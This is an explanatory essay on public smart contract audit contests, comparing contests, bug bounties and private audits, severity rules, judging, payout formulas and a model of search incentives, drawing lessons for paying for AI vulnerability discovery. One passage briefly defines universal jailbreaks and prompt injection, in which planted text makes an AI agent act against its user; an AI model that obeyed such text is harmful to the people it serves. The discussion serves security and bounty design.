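# What public smart contract audit contests teach about markets for AI vulnerability discovery

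## How contests, bounties and private audits buy the search for flaws

An audit contest is a public competition to find flaws in software, usually before its owners put it to use. The owners open the code to anyone, set aside a sum of money and allow one to three weeks for the search. A judge then grades the reports, and the people who submitted valid ones divide the money. Makers of financial programs on blockchains adopted the format in 2021 and have since run hundreds of contests, under published rules and mostly with published results. Few markets for security flaws have left so full a record, and it matters to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) because they too now pay outsiders for flaws in their products. They must also decide how much to pay, whom to pay when ten people find the same flaw, and when to tell the public.

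### Programs that hold money

A blockchain is a ledger kept jointly by many computers, which validate entries and add them in blocks. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger. The Bank for International Settlements, in *The financial stability risks of decentralised finance* (2023), defines it as a self-executing application that can trigger an action when pre-specified conditions hold. A lending contract, for instance, takes one currency as security, lends another, and automatically sells the security if its price drops too far. Decentralized finance is the umbrella term for such services: exchanges, loans, derivatives, asset management and some early forms of insurance. Eurofi's *Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* put the assets held in these programs at roughly $95–100 billion in March 2026. By October 30 they had fallen to $83.95 billion, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest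 Since Aug. 21* (2026).

A smart contract holds assets itself, so an attacker who tricks it into making a payment has the money, whereas a bank can often correct a record altered in its software by the next morning. Anyone can read the contract's code on a public ledger and call the functions that its programmers marked as public. Nobody can reverse a transaction once the ledger has recorded it. *Trillion Dollar Security*, a survey of weaknesses in the blockchain Ethereum, describes this as both a guarantee and a hazard. The owners usually can't patch the program either. *Smart contract security*, a guide for developers on Ethereum's website, describes two partial remedies. Owners can keep the balances in one contract and the logic in another that they can replace, or they can build in an emergency stop that blocks the vulnerable functions. An upgrade often needs approval from several parties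 while the attack is already under way, and an emergency stop requires users to trust that the developers won't use it for their own ends.

White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that an attacker stole from Hydration, a blockchain for decentralized finance, by forging a single update to its market price feed. The forged update caused the program to value a small deposit at billions of dollars, and the attacker borrowed against it. Hydration paused its network and offered the attacker a tenth of the money for returning the assets. Flaws can also cause losses without a theft. In 2017, a flaw in the Parity wallet permanently locked up more than $300 million. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, cite industry counts of 149 major incidents and $1.42 billion in losses for 2024, and 135 incidents and $3.67 billion for 2025. The average loss per incident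 thus rose from about $9.5 million to about $27 million.

### Three ways to pay for a search

A project that wants outsiders to find its flaws before a thief does can hire a firm, hold a contest or post a standing reward. Good researchers work under all three arrangements, but the arrangements differ in what triggers payment, and therefore in who loses when nobody finds anything.

In a private audit, the sponsor (the project that pays for the search) hires a firm, which assigns a few reviewers for an agreed period and fee. The sponsor is paying for the reviewers' time, so it owes the fee whether they find twenty flaws or none, and it bears the whole risk of an empty report. Such a report is hard to interpret, because the code may be clean or the reviewers may have missed something. Reviewers also have to prioritize because their time is short. Tong writes in *Why We Acquired Code4rena* that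 auditors at Zellic, the firm that bought the largest contest platform, look first for ways to steal all the funds and sometimes have to neglect minor flaws in less critical code. A subsidy program on the blockchain Arbitrum paid for 14 completed audits covering 21,882 lines of code in total. The hired firms identified 297 vulnerabilities, or about 21 per audit, and eight of the 297 were critical. A committee had picked these projects from a much larger field of applicants, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

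A bug bounty shifts the risk of a fruitless search from the sponsor to the researcher (anyone who searches for flaws and reports them). The sponsor posts prices for valid reports of flaws, usually in a system already in use, and leaves the offer open. A researcher may work for a month and find nothing, in which case the sponsor owes nothing, though it still has to triage incoming reports, sorting them into valid, invalid, duplicate and urgent. The sponsor gives up a ceiling on its total cost, because it sets a price per flaw without knowing how many flaws there are. *Smart contract security* recommends a price in proportion to the funds at stake, so that reporting a flaw can compete with stealing the funds. Immunefi, the main bounty platform in this field, finds that about half of its active programs surface at least one critical flaw in a given year, a share that has hardly changed in five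 years. Immunefi makes its money from bounties and has reason to stress this figure, but the figure still suggests that many critical flaws survive past launch, when the contracts already hold users' money.

An audit contest combines features of a private audit and a bug bounty. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) describes the basic design, in which a project promises a prize pool that participants share according to the severity and uniqueness of their findings. The sponsor knows the maximum cost beforehand, as with an audit. Researchers are paid for results, as with a bounty, but each researcher's share also depends on what the others find. If participants find thirty severe flaws instead of three, the sponsor pays the same total and each flaw earns less.

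The risk that a contest turns up no serious flaw has shifted from sponsors to researchers as a group. Suppose a contest has a pool of $100,000 and nobody finds a flaw of high or medium severity. Around 2022, when unconditional pools were common, the usual rule at Code4rena, the platform that Zellic bought, would have divided the main pool among researchers who submitted satisfactory reports on minor issues, and the sponsor would have got nothing back. Tong's *Code4rena will run audit contests for free* sets out the later standard terms, under which the sponsor recovers $96,000, the three best reports on minor issues earn a total of $4,000, and the judge receives a separate fee. The refund gives the sponsor a direct interest in the grading, because if the only finding is on the border between medium and minor, the judge's decision determines whether the sponsor gets the $96,000 back.

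| | Private audit | Audit contest | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the search happens | Usually before launch, in an agreed period | Usually before launch, over one to three weeks | After launch, with no end date |
| Who searches | A few hired reviewers | Anyone who registers, often a hundred or more | Anyone, at any time |
| What the money buys | Time | Results relative to other entrants | Results at a posted price |
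| Sponsor's cost if nobody finds a serious flaw | The full fee | The full pool, or a small part of it if the pool is conditional | Triage only |
| Researcher's pay for finding nothing | The usual fee | None | None |
| Limit on the sponsor's cost | Fixed fee | Fixed pool | None, unless the sponsor sets a cap |

No contest, bounty or private audit guarantees that code is free of flaws. Sherlock, a rival platform that sells all three, warns in its terms that customers pay for access to a structured process and its outputs, and that reviewers may miss things. Sherlock and Zellic both advise projects to buy a private audit first and a contest afterwards. They have a financial interest in selling both, but the advice has some logic, because a small team that talks daily with the developers can correct a bad design, and a crowd works best on code that will no longer change.

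### One contest from start to finish

Under Code4rena's 2026 rules, the contest process begins with scope, the exact list of files that researchers may attack for money. A scout, whom the platform pays a flat $500, checks the list and the state of the code. The sponsor must hand over all code, documentation and notes at least two business days before the contest starts, and the code does not change after that. Sherlock calls this the scope freeze. The review applies to one pinned version, and any later change falls outside it unless somebody reviews it again. The freeze also lets a judge establish whether two people have reported the same flaw, because both were reading the same lines.

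Next, the platform recommends a standard prize pool based on the amount of code, and a sponsor who wants more or better researchers can raise it. Submissions then open, typically for one to three weeks. Researchers report each flaw of high or medium severity separately and combine all minor ones in a single report. For contracts in Solidity, the usual programming language on Ethereum, a serious report must generally include a proof of concept, which is working code that demonstrates the exploit in the sponsor's own test setup. Researchers whose past reports have mostly held up may leave it out. The burden of proof is on the researcher, so the proof counts as insufficient if the judge has to do further research or coding to confirm the report. Nobody may discuss a finding publicly before the final report is published, and anyone who does risks losing the award and being excluded from later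 contests.

The judge and the sponsor start reading reports while submissions are still arriving. The judge, an independent researcher with a record in earlier contests, decides whether each report is valid, how severe the flaw is, and which reports are duplicates, meaning another researcher has reported the same flaw. The sponsor can comment and object but has no vote. In a bounty, the sponsor often decides instead. On Code4rena's bounties, for example, the sponsor's team judges the reports unless the terms say otherwise, and a researcher who disagrees has to appeal.

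After the preliminary rulings, researchers have 48 hours to appeal. Until January 2026, only those with a strong record could do so; since then, anyone who has submitted a report and verified their identity may comment, within limits that depend on their past accuracy. They may explain the evidence they already submitted but not add new evidence. The judge then finalizes the rulings, and the platform calculates the awards and pays them in two batches, the second for winners who submitted their tax documents late.

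The sponsor meanwhile repairs the code. Because a fix can fail or introduce a new flaw, some sponsors pay for a second, smaller contest on the repairs, often open only to those who did best in the first. Finally, the platform publishes a report of every confirmed flaw of high or medium severity. In most contests it releases all the submissions with the report, including rejected ones. Sponsors can buy more privacy. If the contest covers code already in use, the platform hides the submissions from all other researchers once the entry period ends.

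### From one platform to five

Code4rena ran the first contests in 2021, and a typical one drew 5 to 12 competitors. When more than 20 entered for an $80,000 pool from a project called Spartan Protocol, Code4rena announced a record. It advertised that competitors would not be working on speculation, because new code was sure to contain flaws and a valid report earned money even if someone else had reported the same flaw first. The claim was fair at the time, since half of the participants had earned over $15,000 each after four months of contests.

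Code4rena's review of the year, *2022* (2022), reports 134 contests, 349 unique high-severity flaws and more than $9 million in rewards, or about $67,000 and 2.6 such flaws per contest. It also describes a project that bought both a contest and a conventional audit, and got 983% more engineer hours from the contest in a third of the time. Hours are a poor measure of coverage when many people read the same files, and much of that extra time must have gone into finding the same flaws again. Researchers bore the cost of this repetition. In *A year of Competitive Audits*, the researcher milotruck describes reviewing 3,500 lines in February 2023, finding one valid medium-severity flaw, placing 49th and receiving $142.85.

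Rivals copied the format and varied it. By August 2024 Runtime Verification named five main platforms, Code4rena, Sherlock, Immunefi, CodeHawks and Cantina, with ten contests open at once. Sherlock adds a designated senior reviewer to the open field, so that someone is responsible for the whole review. Immunefi ran bounties before it added contests. The platforms drew on the same pool of talent, and Code4rena came to accept a top-50 place on the Sherlock, Cantina or Immunefi ranking in place of a record of its own. Nobody can study ten codebases in two weeks, so sponsors in a crowded month were bidding against each other for the same few dozen people.

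Running Code4rena brought in little profit. Zellic, which makes its money from private audits, had bought the platform by September 2024 and later dropped its fee. Tong explained that contest software is simple and that the value lies in the community, which also supplied Zellic with recruits. A counter on Code4rena's own site, probably from spring 2025, showed 455 audits, 10,409 registered researchers and 25,152 unique findings, of which 1,365 were of high severity. Code4rena decided in 2026 to wind down. API Evangelist's *Code4rena*, a third-party profile, gives lifetime totals of more than 512 audits, 16,600 researchers and 26,898 findings, 1,607 of them of high severity. About one finding in seventeen, or roughly three per contest, was therefore of the kind that can cost users their money. The researcher totals somewhat overstate how many people took part in each contest, because registration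 is free and Code4rena put average participation at a little over a hundred.

### Two meanings of "AI vulnerability discovery"

"AI vulnerability discovery" can mean finding flaws in AI systems. One such flaw is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole range of requests it should refuse. Another is prompt injection, in which text placed in material that an AI agent reads makes the agent act against its user's wishes. The phrase can also mean using AI to find flaws in ordinary software, as Zellic's tool V12 does. Code4rena came to run V12 on all contest code, and researchers could earn nothing for a flaw that it had also found. The lessons of the contests apply mainly to flaws in AI systems, where companies are still working out how to pay for finding them. AI that searches for flaws matters because it has disrupted the markets those lessons come from.

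It is unclear which payout arrangement would keep skilled people looking for rare, serious flaws when easy ones pay sooner, and whether a fixed pool or a standing price would do this better for a model that the company keeps changing. Companies also need to define a duplicate. Code4rena treats two reports as one flaw if a reasonable fix to the root cause would stop both exploits, but a language model has no faulty line to fix. If ten people get past the same safeguard with ten different wordings, the company has to decide whether it owes one reward or ten, and what it can infer from the repetition about how easily an attacker would get through. Disclosure is harder still. Most contests can keep findings private for some weeks at little risk because the code holds no money yet. A model under test often has users already, and the method that breaks it may also work on a competitor's model,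 so someone must decide whom to tell and how soon.

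## Severity: what counts as a grave flaw and who decides

Severity is the grade a judge gives a flaw for the harm it could do and the conditions an attacker would need. A flaw that lets any stranger empty a lending contract today gets the top grade. A flaw that could cause the same loss only during a market crash usually gets a lower one. Most of a researcher's pay depends on this grade, so the platforms define severity at length and revise their definitions often.

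Severity is separate from the difficulty of the attack. Code4rena's *Severity classifications* for bug bounties disregard the complexity of an exploit and the expertise it takes, presumably because one capable attacker is enough to cause the harm. Severity is also separate from validity, which is whether a report is true and within scope. Under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, the judge rules on validity, quality and severity individually, and a true report can still earn nothing if the researcher has proved it badly. Novelty, meaning whether anyone already knew of the flaw, affects who gets paid and how much, but not the harm, since an attacker can still empty the contract through a flaw that fifty people report.

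### The written criteria

Contest platforms define severity mainly by what an attacker could take and how directly. Immunefi lists types of harm and grades each one. The table compares Code4rena's *Severity classifications* for contests, Sherlock's *Criteria for Issue Validity*, and the default list that Immunefi recommends to its clients. In the table, "gas" means the fee a user pays to run a contract.

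| | Code4rena contests | Sherlock contests | Immunefi bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top grade | High: "Assets can be stolen/lost/compromised directly", or indirectly by a valid attack path without "hand-wavy hypotheticals" | High: direct loss without extensive external conditions, of more than 1% and more than $10 | Critical: direct theft of any user funds other than unclaimed yield, permanent freezing of funds, insolvency, and some other harms such as a manipulated vote |
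| Medium | Harm to the contract's function or availability, or a leak of value that has "external requirements" | Loss of more than 0.01% and more than $10 that needs certain conditions or is highly constrained; or broken core functions | Damage without profit for the attacker, theft of gas, a contract that stops for lack of tokens |
| Trusted administrators | Reckless mistakes are invalid, and misuse of powers is a minor issue | Assumed to act correctly unless the sponsor states otherwise | Attacks that need a privileged address are out of scope |
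| Gas savings | No grade of their own | Invalid | Best-practice advice is out of scope |
| User error | Minor issue at best | Invalid if users harm only themselves | Uncommon user interaction can lower the grade or void the report |

Immunefi also has a High grade between Critical and Medium, for harms such as theft of unclaimed yield or a temporary freeze of funds.

Sherlock measures a loss as a percentage of the affected party's own money, which gives odd results at the extremes. A user who loses $11 of a $900 deposit has lost 1.2%, enough for a High, while a fund that loses $500,000 of a $100 million deposit has lost 0.5%, which on size alone makes the flaw a Medium. Sherlock treats a tiny loss that an attacker can repeat indefinitely as a loss of 100%. A flaw can also be a Medium if it locks funds for more than a week or blocks a time-sensitive function, and a High if it does both. An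 older version of Sherlock's criteria counted locked funds as lost only after a year, and referred to "material" losses without giving a figure.

The exclusions keep out reports that are true but useless to the sponsor. A contract's administrator can often steal from its users, for example, and a hundred researchers could each report this. Cases where an honest administrator does damage unknowingly are harder to judge. Sherlock gives the example of a report that a fee could be set at 200%, which is invalid because common sense rules out such a fee. A report that a 20% fee unexpectedly stops the contract from selling off bad loans can be rated Medium, because the administrator could not have known.

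### Fusaka: severity as a share of the network

The harm from a flaw in a blockchain itself can be hard to measure in money, since the flaw might stop a third of the network's computers. In September 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum, opened a four-week contest on Sherlock for a network upgrade named Fusaka, with a prize pool of up to $2 million. Each Ethereum computer runs one program to process transactions and another to agree on new blocks. Several teams write competing versions of these programs, called clients, and the contest covered 11 of them. The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition* graded flaws by the share of the network an attacker could harm. In these rules, to "slash" a validator is to trigger the penalty that destroys part of the deposit its owner put up for the right to vote on blocks.

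| Grade | Validators slashed | Network split, if trivial to cause | Network brought down by one packet or transaction | Total pool unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | More than 0.01% | At least 0.01% | More than 0.01% | $50,000 |
| Medium | More than 1% | More than 5% | More than 5% | $200,000 |
| High | More than 33% | More than 33% | More than 33% | $500,000 |
| Critical | More than 50% | No separate threshold | All of it, by one transaction that crashes every client | $2,000,000 |

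A flaw was also Critical if it let an attacker create unlimited ether (Ethereum's currency) or steal or burn the ether in all ordinary user accounts.

The foundation published each client's market share, and a bug's grade depended partly on that share. A bug that let a single packet crash Go Ethereum, which had 41% of its market, would be a High. The same bug would be a Medium in Besu (16%) and a Low in Erigon (3%). Judges could raise a grade, and they may have done so at least once. *SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) lists a caching flaw in the client Prysm among the Highs, although Prysm's share was 31%.

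Kamba and Sannai, who entered the contest with an AI auditing tool, count 366 submissions and 101 valid issues. Sherlock reports 99 findings: no Critical, four High (Kamba and Sannai count five), two Medium, eight Low and 85 informational, meaning suggestions that pose no direct security risk. Because no flaw was rated Critical, the pool stopped at $500,000. If the judges had moved one flaw from High to Critical, the pool would have grown by $1.5 million. The foundation's own security team had the final say on that decision, so contestants had to trust the sponsor to grade against its own financial interest.

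A post on Ethereum's research forum, *Ethereum Sherlock 2M USD competition rules*, mocked the definitions. It pointed out that, on a literal reading, an attack that took down the network with two packets instead of one would not rank even as a Low. It also objected that "trivially" was undefined and that an attacker who could slash 1% of validators could perhaps do it 33 times. These objections are fair, and the contest's rules lacked an equivalent of Sherlock's usual provision for repeated attacks. The post also complained that a flaw's grade would depend on an unstated mix of clients, but the foundation's table of market shares specifies that mix. A precise threshold settles whether 31% is a large share, but it doesn't help the judge grade an attack that the drafters had not imagined.

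### Who decides, and how to object

Code4rena appoints one judge per contest. According to Code4rena's *Judges*, candidates must have competed in at least three contests and found at least three high-severity flaws. They may judge a contest they entered only if they give up their awards. In the 48-hour appeal window, most researchers may comment only on their own reports. Under Code4rena's *Post-judging QA (PJQA)*, they may reply to the judge once to answer a question or correct a factual error, and Code4rena suspends the commenting rights of anyone who keeps arguing. The judge's grade is final after the window closes.

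At Sherlock, researchers who have submitted at least one valid issue can vote on the severity of each report, and Sherlock's *Community Judging* sets aside about 8% of the contest pot to pay them. A score called signal determines the weight of each researcher's vote. It rises when their votes match the final outcome and falls when they don't. A Lead Judge then decides the contested cases, typically 1% to 10% of the total, and must explain every ruling. Past rulings are not binding, and in exceptional cases the Lead Judge may also depart from the written criteria, but must then state the guideline, the severity it would normally give and the reasons for choosing another.

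A researcher who disagrees with a ruling has 24 hours to escalate and gives up two points of signal to do so. Sherlock keeps the points even if the appeal succeeds, so the deduction deters some valid appeals as well as invalid ones. The platform had earlier abolished escalations because it expected split votes to reveal the disputed cases anyway, but it has since brought them back with this deduction.

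In Sherlock's bounties, a member of its staff rules on a dispute first. Sherlock admits that this person may be biased, because the platform earns a fee only when a bounty is paid. Either side can then appeal to a committee of seven for $1,000, and after that to an outside voting system for about $15,000 more. These fees make sense for a dispute over a large bounty, but few people would pay them over a contest award of a few hundred dollars.

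### The temptation to overstate

On Sherlock, a High finding carries five times the weight of a Medium, and a minor flaw earns nothing. A researcher with a doubtful finding therefore gains by claiming the higher grade, unless a wrong claim is penalized. The sponsor often prefers the lower grade because of the refund.

Code4rena penalizes researchers for exaggerating severity. Its judges can declare a report insufficient for "clearly overinflated severity", which means it earns nothing and lowers the researcher's accuracy score. They can also mark down people who present minor issues as serious ones. Code4rena's *Submission guidelines* also require stronger proof for higher claimed severity. Only researchers with an accuracy score of 0.4 or more may skip the usual proof of concept, so those who keep exaggerating eventually have to spend time writing one.

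Sherlock mainly penalizes invalid reports. It withholds payment from anyone who has fewer than two valid issues, or whose valid issues make up less than 20% of their submissions since July 2023. These rules replaced a cash penalty. They do little to stop researchers from inflating severity, because a Medium labelled High still counts as valid, and a researcher can be wrong four times out of five and still get paid. Against inflation, Sherlock relies more on its numerical thresholds, which leave less room for argument about size. It recommends a proof of concept for complicated flaws and rejects a report that nobody can understand without one. For Fusaka, the Ethereum Foundation required a proof of concept with every submission.

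Immunefi uses its list to prevent researchers from exaggerating severity. The list classifies a temporary freeze of funds as High, so a researcher can't make it Critical by describing it dramatically. Any dispute is then about which entry applies.

Penalties do not prevent honest mistakes about scope. Judges rejected 37 of the 54 reports that Kamba and Sannai submitted to the Fusaka contest, and the two researchers traced 21 of the rejections to wrong assumptions about trust. Their tool's analysis assumed that the program that processes transactions might send false data to the program that agrees on blocks, but the contest treated the transaction-processing program as trustworthy. This is one team's experience with an automated tool, but it suggests that sponsors could save judges a good deal of reading by stating beforehand what counts as trusted.

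### A loss that needs a rare market

Suppose a lending contract always values a stablecoin, a currency designed to stay at one dollar, at exactly one dollar. The contract lends up to 95% of a deposit's value and holds $10 million of lenders' money. If the coin falls to 80 cents, an attacker can buy a million coins for $800,000, deposit them, borrow $950,000 and never repay the loan, making $150,000. The lenders are left with coins worth $800,000 against a debt of $950,000, a loss of 1.5% of their money, and the attacker can repeat the process.

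On Sherlock, the loss is large enough for a High, but the likely grade is Medium because the loss depends on a fall in price that the attacker can't cause. The rarity of such a fall doesn't affect the grade, because Sherlock stopped considering likelihood in February 2025. The report is out of scope under Immunefi's default rules, which exclude attacks that rely on an outside stablecoin losing its peg, unless the attacker directly causes this through a bug in code.

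Suppose a contest has a pool of $100,000 for researchers, and the only other valid finding is a High that somebody else reported. The finder of the stablecoin flaw would earn about $16,700 if it were judged a Medium, or $50,000 if they persuaded the judge that it was a High. An Immunefi program with the default exclusions would pay nothing. The same company can also treat the flaw differently in contests and bounties. Code4rena's contest criteria allow a Medium rating, though its judges weigh likelihood and might rate it lower, while its bounty criteria contain the same stablecoin exclusion as Immunefi's. Sherlock's *Understanding Critical, High, Medium, and Low Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* warns sponsors that an audit's severity label and a bounty's payout can follow different criteria.

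The difference makes some sense. Before launch, the developers want to hear about the flaw because they can easily fix it by having the contract read the market price. After launch, a sponsor may not want to owe a large bounty for a market risk it has already accepted. But the exclusion leaves a researcher who notices the flaw in a live contract with no financial reason to report it, and a thief can still exploit it when the price falls.

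To demonstrate the $150,000 figure, the researcher can copy the state of the blockchain to a private machine, set the coin's price to 80 cents, run the deposit and the loan, and compare the balances before and after. A judge who runs the same code gets the same figure, so nobody on either platform needs to dispute it. Severity is fairly easy to judge in this field, largely because the harm is usually a sum of money that a short program can demonstrate.

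No one can tell from the program how often a stablecoin loses a fifth of its value, and the platforms handle this differently. CodeHawks still grades likelihood. It is high when an attacker can simply call a function and take the money, and low when, for example, a rarely changed setting must have a particular value in a particular block. Sherlock's judges no longer have to guess these odds, but they may give the same grade to a loss that could happen every month and one that may never happen. When an AI model gives a dangerous answer, there is no balance to compare before and after, so a judge has to estimate the harm as well as the likelihood.

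## Payout rules and the incentive to search

Before spending two weeks on someone else's code, researchers want to know how much finding a flaw would earn them. In a bug bounty, the sponsor posts a fixed price per flaw. Immunefi's *ZKsync Era*, the bounty page for a network that batches transactions and records them on Ethereum, offers at least $20,000 for a High flaw and at least $100,000 for one a grade higher. Those prices don't fall when other people find other flaws. In a contest with a shared prize pool, the sponsor fixes only the total, so nobody knows the price of a flaw until the judging ends.

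Under a winner-takes-all rule, one finder gets the whole reward and anyone else who found the same flaw gets nothing. Hats Finance, another contest platform, used this rule and paid a fixed amount for each flaw to whoever reported it first. milotruck won $11,703 in a Hats Finance contest in August 2023, partly by reporting the contest's only flaw above low severity 48 minutes after the start. But milotruck disliked the rule, because a researcher who stops to write a detailed explanation and a working exploit may lose the reward to somebody faster.

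A sponsor can also guarantee a lead researcher a fee for reading the code, whether or not it contains a flaw.

### What a flaw earns in a shared pool

Code4rena's *Awarding* gives a High flaw 10 points and a Medium flaw 3. The platform divides the prize money among valid findings in proportion to their points. Suppose the prize money is $80,000 and researchers find one High and two Mediums, each reported by only one person. The total is 16 points, so each point is worth $5,000. The table shows what happens if somebody finds a fourth flaw.

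| | Three flaws (16 points) | Fourth flaw is a High (26 points) | Fourth flaw is a Medium (19 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original High | $50,000 | $30,769 | $42,105 |
| Each original Medium | $15,000 | $9,231 | $12,632 |
| Fourth flaw | – | $30,769 | $12,632 |
| Sponsor's cost | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

A second High cuts the payout to the finder of the first by $19,231, even though the first is as dangerous as before and took as much work to find. A shared pool therefore pays the least per flaw when the code is worst. *Shuttle* (2026), a paper on an automated auditing tool, describes a contest that ended in November 2026, in which 896 researchers competed for a $50,000 pool and found 72 distinct High and Medium flaws. That is less than $700 per flaw.

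Code4rena's *Historical info* includes the full award table of a contest for a project named Numoen, with $42,500 for serious flaws. The only High, which one person found, paid $17,616, and a Medium with a single finder paid $5,285. One more High with a single finder would have cut the first to about $12,450. (Code4rena adds 30% to the points of the best report on each flaw. This makes no difference when every flaw has one finder, as in the table above.)

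The ratio between the weights affects which flaws are worth looking for. Suppose a researcher can spend a week on either three Mediums they are sure to find or one High they may miss. On Code4rena, three Mediums are worth 9 points and a High is worth 10, so the High is better only if the chance of finding it is above 90%. Sherlock and CodeHawks weight a High at five times a Medium, which lowers the break-even chance to 60%. In practice the break-even chance is lower still, because many people report the easy flaws, and each duplicate reduces a flaw's total points as well as splitting them among more people. In an example from Cyfrin's *How Payouts Work*, the payout guide for CodeHawks, one auditor finds four flaws, including a High that two others also found, and earns $5,490. Another finds only three, including a High that nobody else found, and earns $11,850.

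### Bonuses, caps and refunds

Code4rena divides a fifth of its prize pool for serious flaws equally between two bonuses. The Hunter bonus goes to the researcher with the highest score for rare flaws. Each high-severity flaw scores 10 points divided by the number of people who found it, and each medium-severity flaw scores 3 points divided by that number, but flaws with five or more reports score nothing. The Gatherer bonus goes to the researcher who found the largest weighted share of the flaws, calculated as 10 times their share of all high-severity flaws plus 3 times their share of all medium-severity flaws.

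Suppose the $80,000 above is what remains of $100,000 after these bonuses, and that Ana found the High and Ben the two Mediums. Ana wins both bonuses and earns $70,000 in total. If Ben also finds the second High, he wins both bonuses instead and earns $69,231, while Ana gets $30,769 for the same work.

Neither bonus does much for someone who spends the whole contest on one deep flaw. For the Hunter bonus, four Mediums that nobody else found score 12, which is more than a single High scores. For the Gatherer bonus, a High counts for about 13 Mediums if the contest turns up 6 Highs and 23 Mediums, but for less than one Medium if it turns up 10 Highs and 2 Mediums. A specialist can hope for the bonuses only when the code has few other flaws. The bonuses mainly encourage strong researchers to read all the code, which is useful to a sponsor but is a different aim from rewarding a long search for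 one deep flaw.

Capping pay for minor findings better suits the search for severe flaws. In the Numoen contest, $7,500 of the $50,000 total went to reports on minor issues and gas savings, and 27 such reports earned money. A researcher could collect this money with little thought. In 2022 milotruck, who had about a day a week for contests, wrote a scanner that searched code for common minor issues and made about $7,000 from the reports. Code4rena's later terms, which set aside 4% of the pool for the three best reports on minor issues, leave more money for serious flaws, but beginners lose a small, fairly dependable income.

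Conditional pools, which refund the sponsor when nobody finds a High or Medium, are harder to assess. Tong also describes a tiered version, in which the sponsor recovers part of the pool if there are Mediums but no Highs. Tong concedes in *Choosing an Audit Competition* that conditional pools generally reduce turnout, and that Code4rena advised against them before they became close to standard. The admission is credible because Tong was selling contests to sponsors, who like refunds.

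A refund removes the pay of people who searched and found nothing serious, but leaves the reward for finding a deep flaw unchanged. Under the older rules, these people could be paid well. In Code4rena's sample distribution for a contest without serious findings, 18 reports on minor issues shared the main pool, and the best earned $18,342. Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2023) lists a $50,000 contest whose nine top earners found no valid bugs and received $2,500 to $7,000 each for "insights". The prospect of such pay gives a good researcher a reason to examine code that probably has no severe flaw left. Refunds deter people most from searching code that others have already audited well, where any remaining flaw is likely to be deep.

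### Paying someone to read the dull parts

Len (2024), in *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions*, argues that contest researchers look for the severe flaws they specialize in and then move on, so the less promising code may not get a proper reading. Len's employer sells audits and benefits from this argument, but the argument follows from how contests award points, since an hour spent confirming that a dull file is sound earns nothing.

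One remedy is guaranteed pay. According to Sherlock's *Lead Senior Watson Selection Process*, a lead researcher earned $7,500 to $12,500 a week, depending on rank, and had to check the sponsor's fixes and help with judging. Such pay could leave less for the crowd. *Potential judging setup*, a proposal for Sherlock contests, would split a $75,000 contest into $50,000 for the pot, $20,000 for guaranteed senior pay, $3,500 for judging and $1,500 for Sherlock.

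In some contests, Code4rena tied the pay of designated leads to results by dividing a separate pool among them according to their Gatherer scores. A lead who ranked too low lost half or all of their share, and outsiders who had beaten the top lead could win some of the money. These rules kept the leads working but also gave them the same reason as everyone else to skip files that looked safe.

### A model of the decision to search

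*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models how people decide whether to join such a search. A sponsor invites *n* people to look for one flaw. Each person knows their own cost of searching, mostly time, but not the others'. Anyone who searches finds the flaw with probability *q*, independently of the others. If several people find it, the sponsor draws one at random to receive the prize *V*. Splitting the prize equally among the finders would give each the same pay on average, so the model also fits a shared pool with a single flaw, apart from the extra reduction for duplicates.

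The expected prize is the same for everyone who searches, so the people with low costs join and the others stay out. Gersbach and colleagues prove that any equilibrium takes this form, which they call a threshold strategy: search if your cost is below a certain level. Somebody whose cost is exactly at the threshold breaks even:

threshold cost = *V* × (chance that anyone finds the flaw) ÷ (expected number of searchers)

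A larger prize or an easier flaw raises the threshold. More invitations lower it because each searcher has more rivals, and this can reduce the overall chance of success. In one of the paper's examples, everyone who searches finds the flaw, but for most people searching costs nearly as much as the prize. With two people invited, each has a 17% chance of being willing to search, and the sponsor gets the flaw 31.1% of the time. With four, each has only an 8% chance, and the sponsor's success rate drops to 29.2%. The loss is small, and the success rate starts to recover with the fifth invitation. Gersbach and colleagues also show that more invitations always help if the flaw is hard enough to find, so the effect of added rivals gives a sponsor looking for deep flaws little reason to keep the crowd small.

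A very large crowd can still fail. Suppose anyone may enter and the cheapest searcher has a cost of *c*. People keep joining until even the cheapest searchers only break even. Let *m* be the expected number of finds, which is the number of searchers times *q*. When many people each have a small, independent chance, the probability that all of them miss the flaw is e⁻ᵐ, so the chance of success is 1 − e⁻ᵐ. The sponsor expects to pay *V*(1 − e⁻ᵐ), and the *m*/*q* searchers together spend *cm*/*q*. Setting these two amounts equal gives

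(1 − e⁻ᵐ)/*m* = *c*/(*qV*)

The table applies this to a flaw that each searcher has a 1% chance of finding, at a cost of at least $500.

| Prize | *c*/(*qV*) | Expected searchers | Expected finds *m* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| $60,000 | 0.83 | 38 | 0.38 | 31% |
| $100,000 | 0.50 | 159 | 1.59 | 80% |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | 392 | 3.92 | 98% |

With a prize of $50,000, somebody searching alone would expect to win 1% of it, or $500, which just covers the cost of searching. A single rival turns this into a loss, so inviting more people makes no difference. With a prize of $100,000, people stop joining at about 159 searchers, which leaves a 20% chance that all of them miss the flaw. The paper's section on large contests has an example with the same ratio of cost to a lone searcher's expected winnings, 0.5 (a prize of 1, a chance of one half and a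 lowest cost of one quarter). The chance of success in that example is 48% with ten people invited, 74% with a hundred, and about 79.7% with a very large crowd. If some people would search at no cost, for enjoyment or reputation, a large enough crowd will almost certainly find the flaw.

The paper also gives a formula for the best prize in a very large contest. If finding the flaw described in the table is worth $1 million to the sponsor, the best prize is about $158,000, which gives a 95% chance of finding it. If finding it is worth $10 million, the best prize rises only to about $266,000, because the smaller prize already buys most of the available search.

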